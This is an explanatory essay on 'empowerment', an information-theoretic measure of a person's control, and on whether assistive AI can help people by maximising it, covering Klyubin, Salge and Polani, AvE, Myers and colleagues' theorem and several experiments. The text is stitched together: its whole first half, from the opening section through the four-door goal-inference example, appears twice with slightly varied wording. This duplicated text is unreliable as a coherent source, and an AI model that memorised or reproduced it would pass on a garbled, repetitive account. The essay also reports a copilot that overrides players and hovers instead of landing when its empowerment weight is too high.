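# Empowering people toward outcomes they do not want

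## What empowerment measures and why it was proposed as a way to help people

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much someone's actions can change what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, and its unit is the bit. A prisoner in a locked cell has much less empowerment than a healthy person with money and a car. Researchers first proposed it as a drive for robots and simulated animals to follow when nobody had given them a task. Some of them later proposed that a machine could help a person by trying to raise that person's empowerment, without first finding out what the person wants.

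Whether more empowerment makes people better off depends a good deal on the exact definition of empowerment.

### Options as a quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment in two short papers in 2005. In *Empowerment*, they noted that anyone who builds an adaptive system has to write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for each task. They wanted a single rule for every task, and living things seemed to offer a hint. A bacterium does well near sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank, a person with more money, and an Othello player in positions with more legal moves. Each of these advantages leaves more options afterwards. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* turned this into a maxim: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

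A survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also titled *Empowerment*, gives a more everyday example. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they would say so without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. Salge and colleagues say that what people value here is preparedness.

A measure of a person's control should count the different results they can bring about, rather than the actions available to them, and it should be lower when those results depend on chance. A hundred actions that all end the same way give no control, and an action with a random result gives less control than one with a certain result. Information theory already had a way to measure this.

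One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two such answers, so it is worth two bits. The *entropy* of an outcome, written $H$, is the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other. If $A$ stands for what a person does and $S$ for the state of the world afterwards, then

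$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The first term measures the variety of outcomes. The second measures the variety that remains once an observer knows what the person did, which is due to chance. Subtracting the second from the first gives the variety that the person's actions account for.

Shannon's own concern was a sender who transmits signals down a noisy line to a receiver. How much gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, and the *channel capacity* is the most that the sender can get through by choosing those frequencies well. Klyubin and colleagues carried this over to acting in the world. The actions are the message, the world is the line, and the later state is what arrives. Empowerment in a state $s$ is the capacity of that line:

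$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid s).$$

Here $n$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps after which the result is observed. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the $n$ actions, so empowerment describes what a person could do, whether or not they act in the way that attains the maximum. In the 2005 papers, $S$ was the reading of the agent's own sensors, so control that the agent could never perceive did not count. Most later work on helping people uses the state of the world instead.

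The deduction for chance lowers a person's empowerment when their actions control outcomes less reliably. Suppose a person has two buttons, one for each of two doors. If each button always opens its own door, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button opens its own door nine times in ten and the other door once in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. If either button opens a door at random, the outcomes are as varied as before, but the person has 0 bits because their choice of button doesn't affect which door opens.

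### The log-count rule

Where chance plays no part, the formula shrinks to a count. Salge and colleagues give the derivation. Every sequence of actions now has exactly one result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely, which a person can arrange by spreading their choices evenly over the reachable outcomes. The entropy of $N$ equally likely outcomes is $\log_2 N$. So

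$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable states the person can reach in $n$ steps.

Suppose a person is about to leave a room, and futures differ only in where they come out. With one usable door, everything they can do ends in the same place, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Two doors to different places give $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and four give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A door into a corridor that another door already reaches adds nothing. Each doubling of the number of places adds one bit, so the second door adds a whole bit, while a fifth would add about a third of one. If staying in the room also counted as a future, one, two and four doors would give 1, 1.58 and 2.32 bits.

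Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stand still. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits for two. For five steps, the agent has 3,125 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so it can reach only 61 cells and its empowerment is 5.93 bits.

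They also put the agent in a walled maze of 100 cells, where the scores depend heavily on the horizon. At one step, the lowest-scoring cells get 1 bit, because the agent can only stay put or back out, and the highest get 2.32. These scores reflect little more than how many walls adjoin each cell. At ten steps, the scores run from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells, and cells with a short average walk to the rest of the maze tend to score higher. A short corridor off a busy junction and one off a long dead end score alike at one step but very differently at ten. The mathematics doesn't determine the right horizon, so whoever applies the measure has to pick one.

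### What people could do and what they do

The maximum in the definition makes empowerment a measure of potential. Dropping it gives a different quantity. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, defined *effective empowerment* as the information that a person's actions carry into the future when that person behaves as they actually do:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

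The symbols $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ stand for the actual behaviour of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ for the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ for the state at a randomly drawn later moment. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, replaces the horizon. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the later moments lie.

One reason was practical, since an assistant can watch what a person does but has no samples of all the other ways that person could behave. Another was the hope of helping people toward the states they actually head for, rather than toward every possible state.

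In the room with four doors, a person who picks among all four equally has 2 bits of effective empowerment, which equals their potential empowerment. Someone who picks at random between two of the doors has 1 bit, and someone who always leaves by the same door has none, even though the other three are open. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) defines potential empowerment as the highest value that effective empowerment could take in a given place. It credits the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy and illustrates it with a hiker. A hiker who wants potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts from it. Effective empowerment appears when hikers go down by different trails.

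The person who always uses one door may know exactly what they want and get it every time, yet they score zero on the effective version of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the general point that a person who pursues a known goal by a fixed plan leaves nothing to chance, and so generates no information of this kind. Variation returns when one averages over many people with different aims, or over one person on different days. But the quantity measures how much behaviour varies and how far the variation reaches, not how well anyone is doing.

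### From the machine's own options to a person's

In early work, simulated agents acted to increase their own empowerment. They would balance a pole or keep a bicycle upright without being told to, because they could still do many things from those positions. They would also avoid destruction, because an agent that has broken down cannot affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied empowerment to people as well as to the robot itself. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to preserve itself. To follow them, a robot would have to understand words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani proposed replacing the laws with three quantities. The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation. The capacity of the channel from the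 human's actions to the robot's sensors stands in for obedience, since it is high only when the person can reliably affect the robot. The human's empowerment, calculated from the human's own actions and senses, stands in for human safety, and the robot chooses its behaviour to keep it high.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but does not harm the robot. They computed the person's empowerment for each position the robot could take. It is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person, in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. The robot has a reason to block the beam only while the person is close enough to get through within the horizon. The robot's program does not specify what a laser is or that the person might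 want to cross.

The paper presents empowerment as a heuristic, explicitly not as a complete account of ethical conduct for robots. It also identifies the time horizon as a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a vastly longer one to handle anything that restricts a person's freedom now and benefits them later, as environmental law does.

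In another of their examples, an agent that values empowerment may like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because that gives it another option. It will not jump, because it would have few or no options at the bottom. They did not draw out what this means for a robot that assists a person. An agent acting on its own behalf both values the option and declines to use it, but when a robot keeps that option available to a person, the person decides whether to jump.

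### Why not work out what the person wants?

Much of the research on assistive machines uses *goal inference*, in which an assistant watches a person's behaviour, estimates their goal, and helps them pursue it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", describes how this can fail. The assistant needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour, and people do not behave as the usual models assume. It also needs a list of candidate goals, but the true goal is hard to pick out from a long list and may be missing from a short one.

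They illustrate the problem with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through C. A robot that relies on goal inference watches the person, wrongly infers that they are heading for B, and opens B. A robot that relies on empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. If futures are again distinguished by where the person comes out, the log-count rule gives 0 bits for opening B alone and 1 bit for opening B and C. Opening A and D as well would still give 1 bit. The person gets through C without the robot inferring where they were going.

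An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can get in their way. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant was wrong or unsure about the person's destination, it sometimes pushed a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. The assistant learned nothing new from this, so it never corrected itself, and both stayed stuck until the trial ended. An assistant trying to increase the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because a blocked square is one fewer place the person can reach. This is the strongest part of the case for empowerment, but I think it is also the most limited, because Du and colleagues found that goal inference did better whenever the list of possible goals was short and included the right one.

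## What empowerment measures and why it was proposed as a way to help people

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much someone's actions can change what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and its unit is the bit. A prisoner in a locked cell has very little empowerment, while a healthy person with money and a car has a good deal. Researchers first proposed it as a drive for robots and simulated animals to follow when nobody had given them a task. Some of them later proposed that a machine could help a person by trying to raise that person's empowerment, without first finding out what the person wants.

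Whether more empowerment makes people better off depends a good deal on the details of its definition.

### Options as a quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the idea in two short papers in 2005. In *Empowerment*, they objected that anyone who builds an adaptive system has to write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for each task. They wanted a single rule that would work for every task, and examples from living things suggested one. A bacterium does well near sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank, a person with more money, and an Othello player in positions with more legal moves. Each of these advantages leaves its owner with more options afterwards. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* turned this into a maxim: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

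Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give a more everyday example in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they would say so without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one. Salge and colleagues call what people value here preparedness.

A measure of a person's control should count the different results their actions can produce, not the actions themselves, and it should be lower when chance affects which result follows. A hundred actions that all end the same way give no control, and an action with a random result gives less control than one with a certain result. Information theory already had a way to calculate this.

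One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two such answers, so it is worth two bits. The *entropy* of an outcome, written $H$, is the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other. If $A$ stands for what a person does and $S$ for the state of the world afterwards, then

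$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The first term measures how much outcomes vary. The second measures how much they still vary once an observer knows what the person did, which is the variation due to chance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variation that the person's actions account for.

Shannon's own concern was a sender who transmits signals down a noisy line to a receiver. How much gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, and the *channel capacity* is the most that the sender can get through by choosing those frequencies well. Klyubin and colleagues carried this over to acting in the world. The actions are the message, the world is the line, and the later state is what arrives. Empowerment in a state $s$ is the capacity of that line:

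$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid s).$$

Here $n$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps after which the result is measured. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the $n$ actions, so empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. In the 2005 papers, $S$ was the reading of the agent's own sensors, so control that the agent could never perceive did not count. Later work on helping people often uses the state of the world instead.

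Suppose a person has two buttons and two doors. If each button always opens its own door, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button opens its own door nine times in ten and the other door once in ten, the deduction for chance lowers this to about 0.53 bits. If either button opens a door at random, the outcomes are as varied as before, but the person has 0 bits because nothing they do affects which door opens.

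### The log-count rule

Where chance plays no part, the formula shrinks to a count. Salge and colleagues give the derivation. Every sequence of actions now has exactly one result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely, which a person can arrange by spreading their choices evenly over the outcomes within reach. The entropy of $N$ equally likely outcomes is $\log_2 N$. So

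$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable states the person can reach in $n$ steps.

Suppose a person is about to leave a room, and futures differ only in where the person comes out. With one usable door, every way out leads to the same place, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Two doors to different places give $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and four give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A door into a corridor that another door already reaches adds nothing. Each doubling of the number of places adds one bit, so the second door adds a whole bit, while a fifth would add about a third of one. The score also depends on what counts as a future. If staying in the room counted as one, the rooms with one, two and four doors would score 1, 1.58 and 2.32 bits.

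Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stand still. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits for two. Over five steps the agent has 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. It can reach only 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits.

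They also put the agent in a walled maze of 100 cells, where the horizon affects the scores. At one step, the worst-placed cells score 1 bit, because the agent can only stay put or back out, and the best-placed score 2.32 bits. These scores reflect little more than how many walls adjoin each cell. At ten steps, the scores run from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells, and the high-scoring cells tend to be a short walk, on average, from the rest of the maze. A dead end just off a busy junction and one at the bottom of a long passage score the same at one step but can score very differently at ten. The mathematics doesn't determine the right horizon, so whoever applies the measure has to pick one.

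### What people could do and what they do

The maximum in the definition makes empowerment a measure of potential. Dropping it gives a different quantity. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, defined *effective empowerment* as the information that a person's actions carry into the future when that person behaves as they actually do:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

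Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the actual behaviour of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly drawn later time. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, replaces the horizon. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the further ahead that later time tends to be.

Their reasons were partly practical, because an assistant can watch what a person does but has no samples of the other ways that person could behave. They also hoped to help people toward the states people actually head for, rather than toward every possible state.

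In the room with four doors, a person who picks among all four equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment, the same as the potential figure. Someone who picks at random between two of the doors has 1 bit. Someone who always leaves by the same door has none, even though the other three are open. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes potential empowerment as the highest value that effective empowerment could take in a given place. The paper credits the distinction to an earlier researcher, Philippe Capdepuy, and illustrates it with a hiker. A hiker who wants potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because many trails start from it. The hiker has effective empowerment when descending by different trails on different occasions.

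The person who always uses one door may know exactly what they want and get it every time, yet the effective version of empowerment is zero for them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the general point that once the goal is known, a person who pursues it by a fixed plan generates no information of this kind, because the plan leaves nothing to chance. Variation returns when one averages over many people with different aims, or over one person on different days. But the quantity measures how much behaviour varies and how far the variation reaches, not how well anyone is doing.

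### From the machine's own options to a person's

In early work, simulated agents acted to increase their own empowerment. Such an agent would balance a pendulum or keep a bicycle upright without being instructed to, because it can still do many things from those positions. It would also avoid destruction, because an agent that has broken down cannot affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied empowerment to people as well as to the robot itself. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to preserve itself. To follow them, a robot would have to understand words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani proposed using three quantities instead. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation. The capacity of the channel from the human's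 actions to the robot's sensors replaces obedience, since it is high only when the person can reliably affect the robot. The human's empowerment, calculated from the human's actions and senses, replaces the rule against harm, and the robot chooses its behaviour to keep that empowerment high.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. They computed the person's empowerment for each place where the robot might stand. It is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. The robot has a reason to block the beam only while the person is close enough to get through. It needs a model of how the beam affects the person's movements, but no information about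 whether the person wants to cross.

The proposal explicitly presents empowerment as a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical conduct for robots. It also identifies the horizon as a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a vastly longer one to handle anything that restricts a person's freedom now and benefits them later, as environmental law does.

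In another of their examples, an agent that values empowerment may like to stand where it could jump off a cliff. It won't jump, because it would break or face a long climb back, but it wants to have the choice. An agent acting on its own behalf both values this option and decides not to use it. When a robot assists a person, the robot keeps the cliff edge within reach, but the person decides what to do there.

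### Why not work out what the person wants?

The obvious way for a machine to help someone is to estimate their goal from their behaviour and act on that estimate. This is called *goal inference*, and much of the work on assistive machines uses it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", describes what can go wrong. The assistant needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour, and people do not always behave as the usual models assume. It also needs a list of candidate goals. The true goal is hard to identify in a long list and may be missing from a short one.

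In their example, a robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that relies on goal inference watches the person, wrongly concludes that they are heading for B, and acts on that conclusion. A robot that relies on empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. If futures are again distinguished by where the person comes out, the log-count rule gives 0 bits for opening B alone and 1 bit for opening B and C. Opening A and D as well would still give 1 bit. The person can therefore get through C without the robot having to infer where they are going.

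An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can do worse than fail to help. Du and colleagues simulated a person hemmed in by heavy blocks, with an assistant that could move them. When the assistant was wrong or unsure about the person's destination, it sometimes pushed a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. The assistant learned nothing new from the waiting, so it never corrected itself, and both stayed put until the trial ended. An assistant that aimed to increase the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because a blocked square is one fewer place the person can be. This advantage depends on the guess being bad. Du and colleagues found that goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and contained the right one.

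Goal inference also faces a deeper objection that better guessing would not answer. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) cites arguments that human goals change and that behaviour may not be enough to identify them. If so, an assistant that waits until it has found a person's true aim may be waiting for something that does not exist.

Part of the appeal is also moral. Du and colleagues imagine someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. The person gets there either way, but only walks there themselves if the robot clears the path. Myers and colleagues compare the assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make important decisions rather than choosing the best outcome in advance. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea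 to language models. It describes a coding assistant that writes only the easily predicted parts of a program, on the reasoning that predictable text involves little choice, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

### Influence, attainment and welfare

Empowerment measures a person's influence, or how much their actions can make a difference. Using it to measure help relies on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that influence lets people get what they pursue (*attainment*), and the second is that getting it is good for them (*welfare*).

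Suppose the person in the room with four doors wants to reach the garden, but none of the doors leads there. They have 2 bits of influence and no chance of reaching it. If three of the doors are walled up and the fourth is changed to open onto the garden, their influence falls to 0 bits, but they are certain to get there.

Empowerment researchers have known about this gap from the start. Klyubin and colleagues remarked in 2005 that if a creature in total darkness could produce a flash visible to its own eyes, evolution toward higher empowerment would preserve the flash, whether or not it was useful. Salge and colleagues warned in their survey that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a desired goal that lies in a state with few options. Both remarks concerned an agent acting for itself, whose designer can add a particular goal if they want one. This remedy is not available to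 an assistant that has given up on learning the user's goal.

Achieving some goals even means giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places it can go on holiday. They name this as perhaps the main risk of their method, since nobody wants assistants that discourage people from having children.

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. They propose measuring attainment directly, as the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. This closes the gap between influence and attainment, but it requires deciding which goals count, and it still does not measure welfare. A person who is trying to stop drinking may, on a bad evening, want the bottle in the next room. Unlocking the door would increase their influence and make the bottle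 attainable, but it would still be the wrong thing to do.

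## When more control does bring people closer to their aims

Clearing a blocked hallway helps someone whether they are heading for the kitchen or the stairs, so an assistant can help without knowing which. The case for empowerment as an assistant's objective generalises from situations like this. People can reach most goals more easily when they have more options, so an assistant that adds options should help on average, whatever the goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which is mainly about how helping one person can reduce another's control, cites earlier work suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. A *reward function* assigns each state of the world a number for how much a person wants it.

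A theorem from 2024 gives "on average" an exact meaning, and its assumptions show how much depends on that phrase.

### A floor under average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains what its authors believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It concerns effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual behaviour carries into the future. If the measure looks far enough ahead (if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1), then

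$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and all the places they might start. The number $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. Myers and colleagues model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning the person chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the future reward the action leads to. When $\beta$ is zero, the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they settle on the best action. This model partly answers Heitzig and Potham's objection that classic empowerment doesn't account for people's limited rationality.

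Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on average reward, $\mathcal{J} \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. For a person with $\beta = 5$ and an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats (about 0.36 bits), the average reward is at least 0.27. Doubling this bound takes four times the empowerment, because the bound grows with the square root of empowerment.

The proof relies on what people's actions reveal about their goals. Myers and colleagues argue that over a very long horizon, a single action no longer affects where someone ends up, but their goal still does. A person's actions therefore carry no more information about the distant future than about the goal. Actions can reveal a goal only if the person acts differently for different goals, and a Boltzmann-rational person does that only when some actions bring more reward than others. So informative behaviour implies that the person is getting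 more reward than random actions would bring, and on this scale random actions never bring less than zero. A higher $\beta$ weakens the floor because it makes people react to smaller differences in reward, so their behaviour can be very informative even when their choices barely affect their reward.

A higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Suppose $\beta = e$, so the floor is $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. One assistant gives the person an empowerment of 0.1 and an average reward of 0.9. Another gives them an empowerment of 0.2 and an average reward of 0.5. Both rewards are above their floors, which are 0.32 and 0.45, so both cases are consistent with the theorem. But an assistant built to maximise empowerment would behave like the second, which leaves the person worse off.

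### No state is bad on average

The theorem needs an assumption about what people want, which Myers and colleagues call *skill coverage*. Suppose each possible person has one unit of desire to divide among all the states of the world. One person might put 0.7 on the garden, 0.2 on the kitchen and 0.1 on the study, while another puts 0.9 on a shed full of toxic fumes. Skill coverage is the assumption that every possible division is equally likely, which Myers and colleagues describe as a uniform prior with zero mean.

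Every state then has the same average reward. With four places, the shed and the garden each get an average share of one quarter. Unlocking a locked shed increases the number of places the person can reach from three to four, or from 1.58 bits to 2 by the log-count rule. Under the assumption, this is exactly as good as unlocking the garden.

The assumption also limits how much people can dislike a state compared with how much they can want one. A person cannot put less than zero weight on a state, so once the average is subtracted, rewards can range only from $-1/|\mathcal{S}|$ to $1 - 1/|\mathcal{S}|$ (up to a scale factor), where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. In a world of 1,000 states, the lowest possible reward is −0.001 and the highest is 0.999.

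The argument that more control benefits people depends entirely on the assumption of skill coverage, which rules out the problem of empowering people toward outcomes they do not want. That problem arises only when some outcomes are bad for most people or terrible for a few, and skill coverage excludes both kinds of outcome.

A uniform prior could be defended for an assistant that knows nothing about people's goals, since it would have no grounds for ranking the shed below the garden. Few designers know that little, though. They may not know where a particular person is going, but they know that people in general do not want to breathe fumes. Myers and colleagues accept that skill coverage is a special case. They note that their argument also works for other distributions of reward, but it then needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. Setting that term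 takes less knowledge than inferring one person's goal, but it still requires some knowledge about goals, which the objective was supposed to do without.

### Reaching a state and getting back from it

The theorem's other assumption, *ergodicity*, concerns the world. It requires that, for some behaviour of the person and the robot, every state has a positive probability of being reached from the starting point. The person need not be able to return from a state after reaching it. A landscape with a cliff therefore satisfies the assumption if someone who starts at the top could visit everything up there and could also end up at the bottom. The assumption also allows for death and bankruptcy. Myers and colleagues point out that any environment that resets to a randomly chosen state, with every state possible, meets the condition automatically. Many video games reset this way, but real life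 does not.

The proof uses a stronger assumption, that the distant future is independent of the person's present state and action once everyone's behaviour is fixed. Reachability from the start does not ensure this. Suppose a person stands before two one-way doors, each leading to a room they can never leave. Every state is reachable, so the condition holds. If $\beta = 1$, the person chooses almost at random, but their choice fixes where they stay forever, which gives them at least 0.84 bits of effective empowerment over a long enough horizon. The theorem's upper bound is $(1/e)^2$ in natural units, or about 0.2 bits, so the inequality fails in this case.

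An obvious fix is to add the assumption that the effects of every action eventually disappear. The theorem would then cover only worlds in which no action does lasting damage, so it would still provide no assurance about irreversible harm.

### Freeing a trapped person

The experiments give better support than the theorem, at least for the tasks they cover. Du and colleagues ran several versions of the simulation described earlier, in which a person trapped by blocks walks greedily toward a goal cell. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up the person started in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other they started in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

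Du and colleagues scored empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. They compared this approach with goal inference under good and bad conditions. The percentages below are success rates, and the numbers in parentheses are average steps to the goal in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
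|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The empowerment assistant never failed, while the goal-inference assistant failed about half the time in the centre when its list of goals was wrong or too long. But from the centre, people took nearly twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant as with a goal-inference assistant that had a short, correct list. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would switch from goal inference to empowerment when it got stuck.

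### Landing, and not landing

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on people, using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot shared the controls. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags, and it overrode the player only when it estimated that the player's input was clearly worse than the best alternative.

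The copilot's training reward had two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The original part rewarded landing at the right place. The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ set the weight of the empowerment part. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues approximated it by simulating ten random flights from the current state and measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied.

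The extra term helped some simulated pilots much more than others. A pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts with the empowerment copilot and 8.5% with the ordinary one. The term made no real difference for a pilot that kept repeating its previous action, which landed successfully in 37.3% of attempts with the empowerment copilot and 38.4% with the ordinary one.

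Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. Du and colleagues varied the order and did not tell players how the copilots differed. Players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). In the survey, players rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier. They also reported feeling more in control with it, with an average score of 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control.

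This is good evidence that a little empowerment improves a copilot that is already learning to land. It is much weaker evidence for replacing goals with empowerment, because both copilots were trained on a reward for landing in the right place.

The results at higher weights support that reading. When $c_{\text{emp}}$ was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and in some cases it prevented landing altogether. Landing reduces empowerment because a craft on the ground can reach far fewer positions than one in steady flight, so the measure favors hovering even though the goal of the game is to land. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by testing weights from 0.00001 to 10 on the simulated pilots and choosing 0.001, which performed best. They could choose the weight this way only because they knew what the pilots were trying to do.

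### Simulated kitchens

In 2024, Myers and colleagues tested effective empowerment on larger problems, including Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained an assistant to maximise the effective empowerment of a simulated cook that imitated human play. This assistant scored higher than one that inferred rewards in all three kitchens, with 91.3 against 39.2 in the most cramped. An assistant using Du and colleagues' older measure, the spread of random futures, did worse in every kitchen than one that acted at random. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 5.1 and the random assistant scored 69.3. The result of maximising empowerment can therefore depend heavily on how researchers estimate it.

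No real people took part in those kitchen tests. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of the rival approach, 16 people each built the same Minecraft structure four times: alone, with each of two trained assistants, and with an expert human. The assistants could not see the target structure. None of the four conditions used an empowerment objective, so we can't learn from the study which approach serves people better.

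### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to the widely used assistants that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then make decisions that belong to the programmer, who has to find and fix the wrong part. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to stop before making those decisions.

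The training needs only finished programs. The researchers cut each program at a random place and used a language model to estimate how probable the program's actual continuation was, given the code so far. They kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, $2^{-\eta}$, and trained the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. The assistant therefore learns to write standard set-up code and to stop where the program could go several ways.

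The connection to effective empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries into the future cannot exceed the uncertainty about that text beforehand:

$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\,\ell^{+} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^{H}_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

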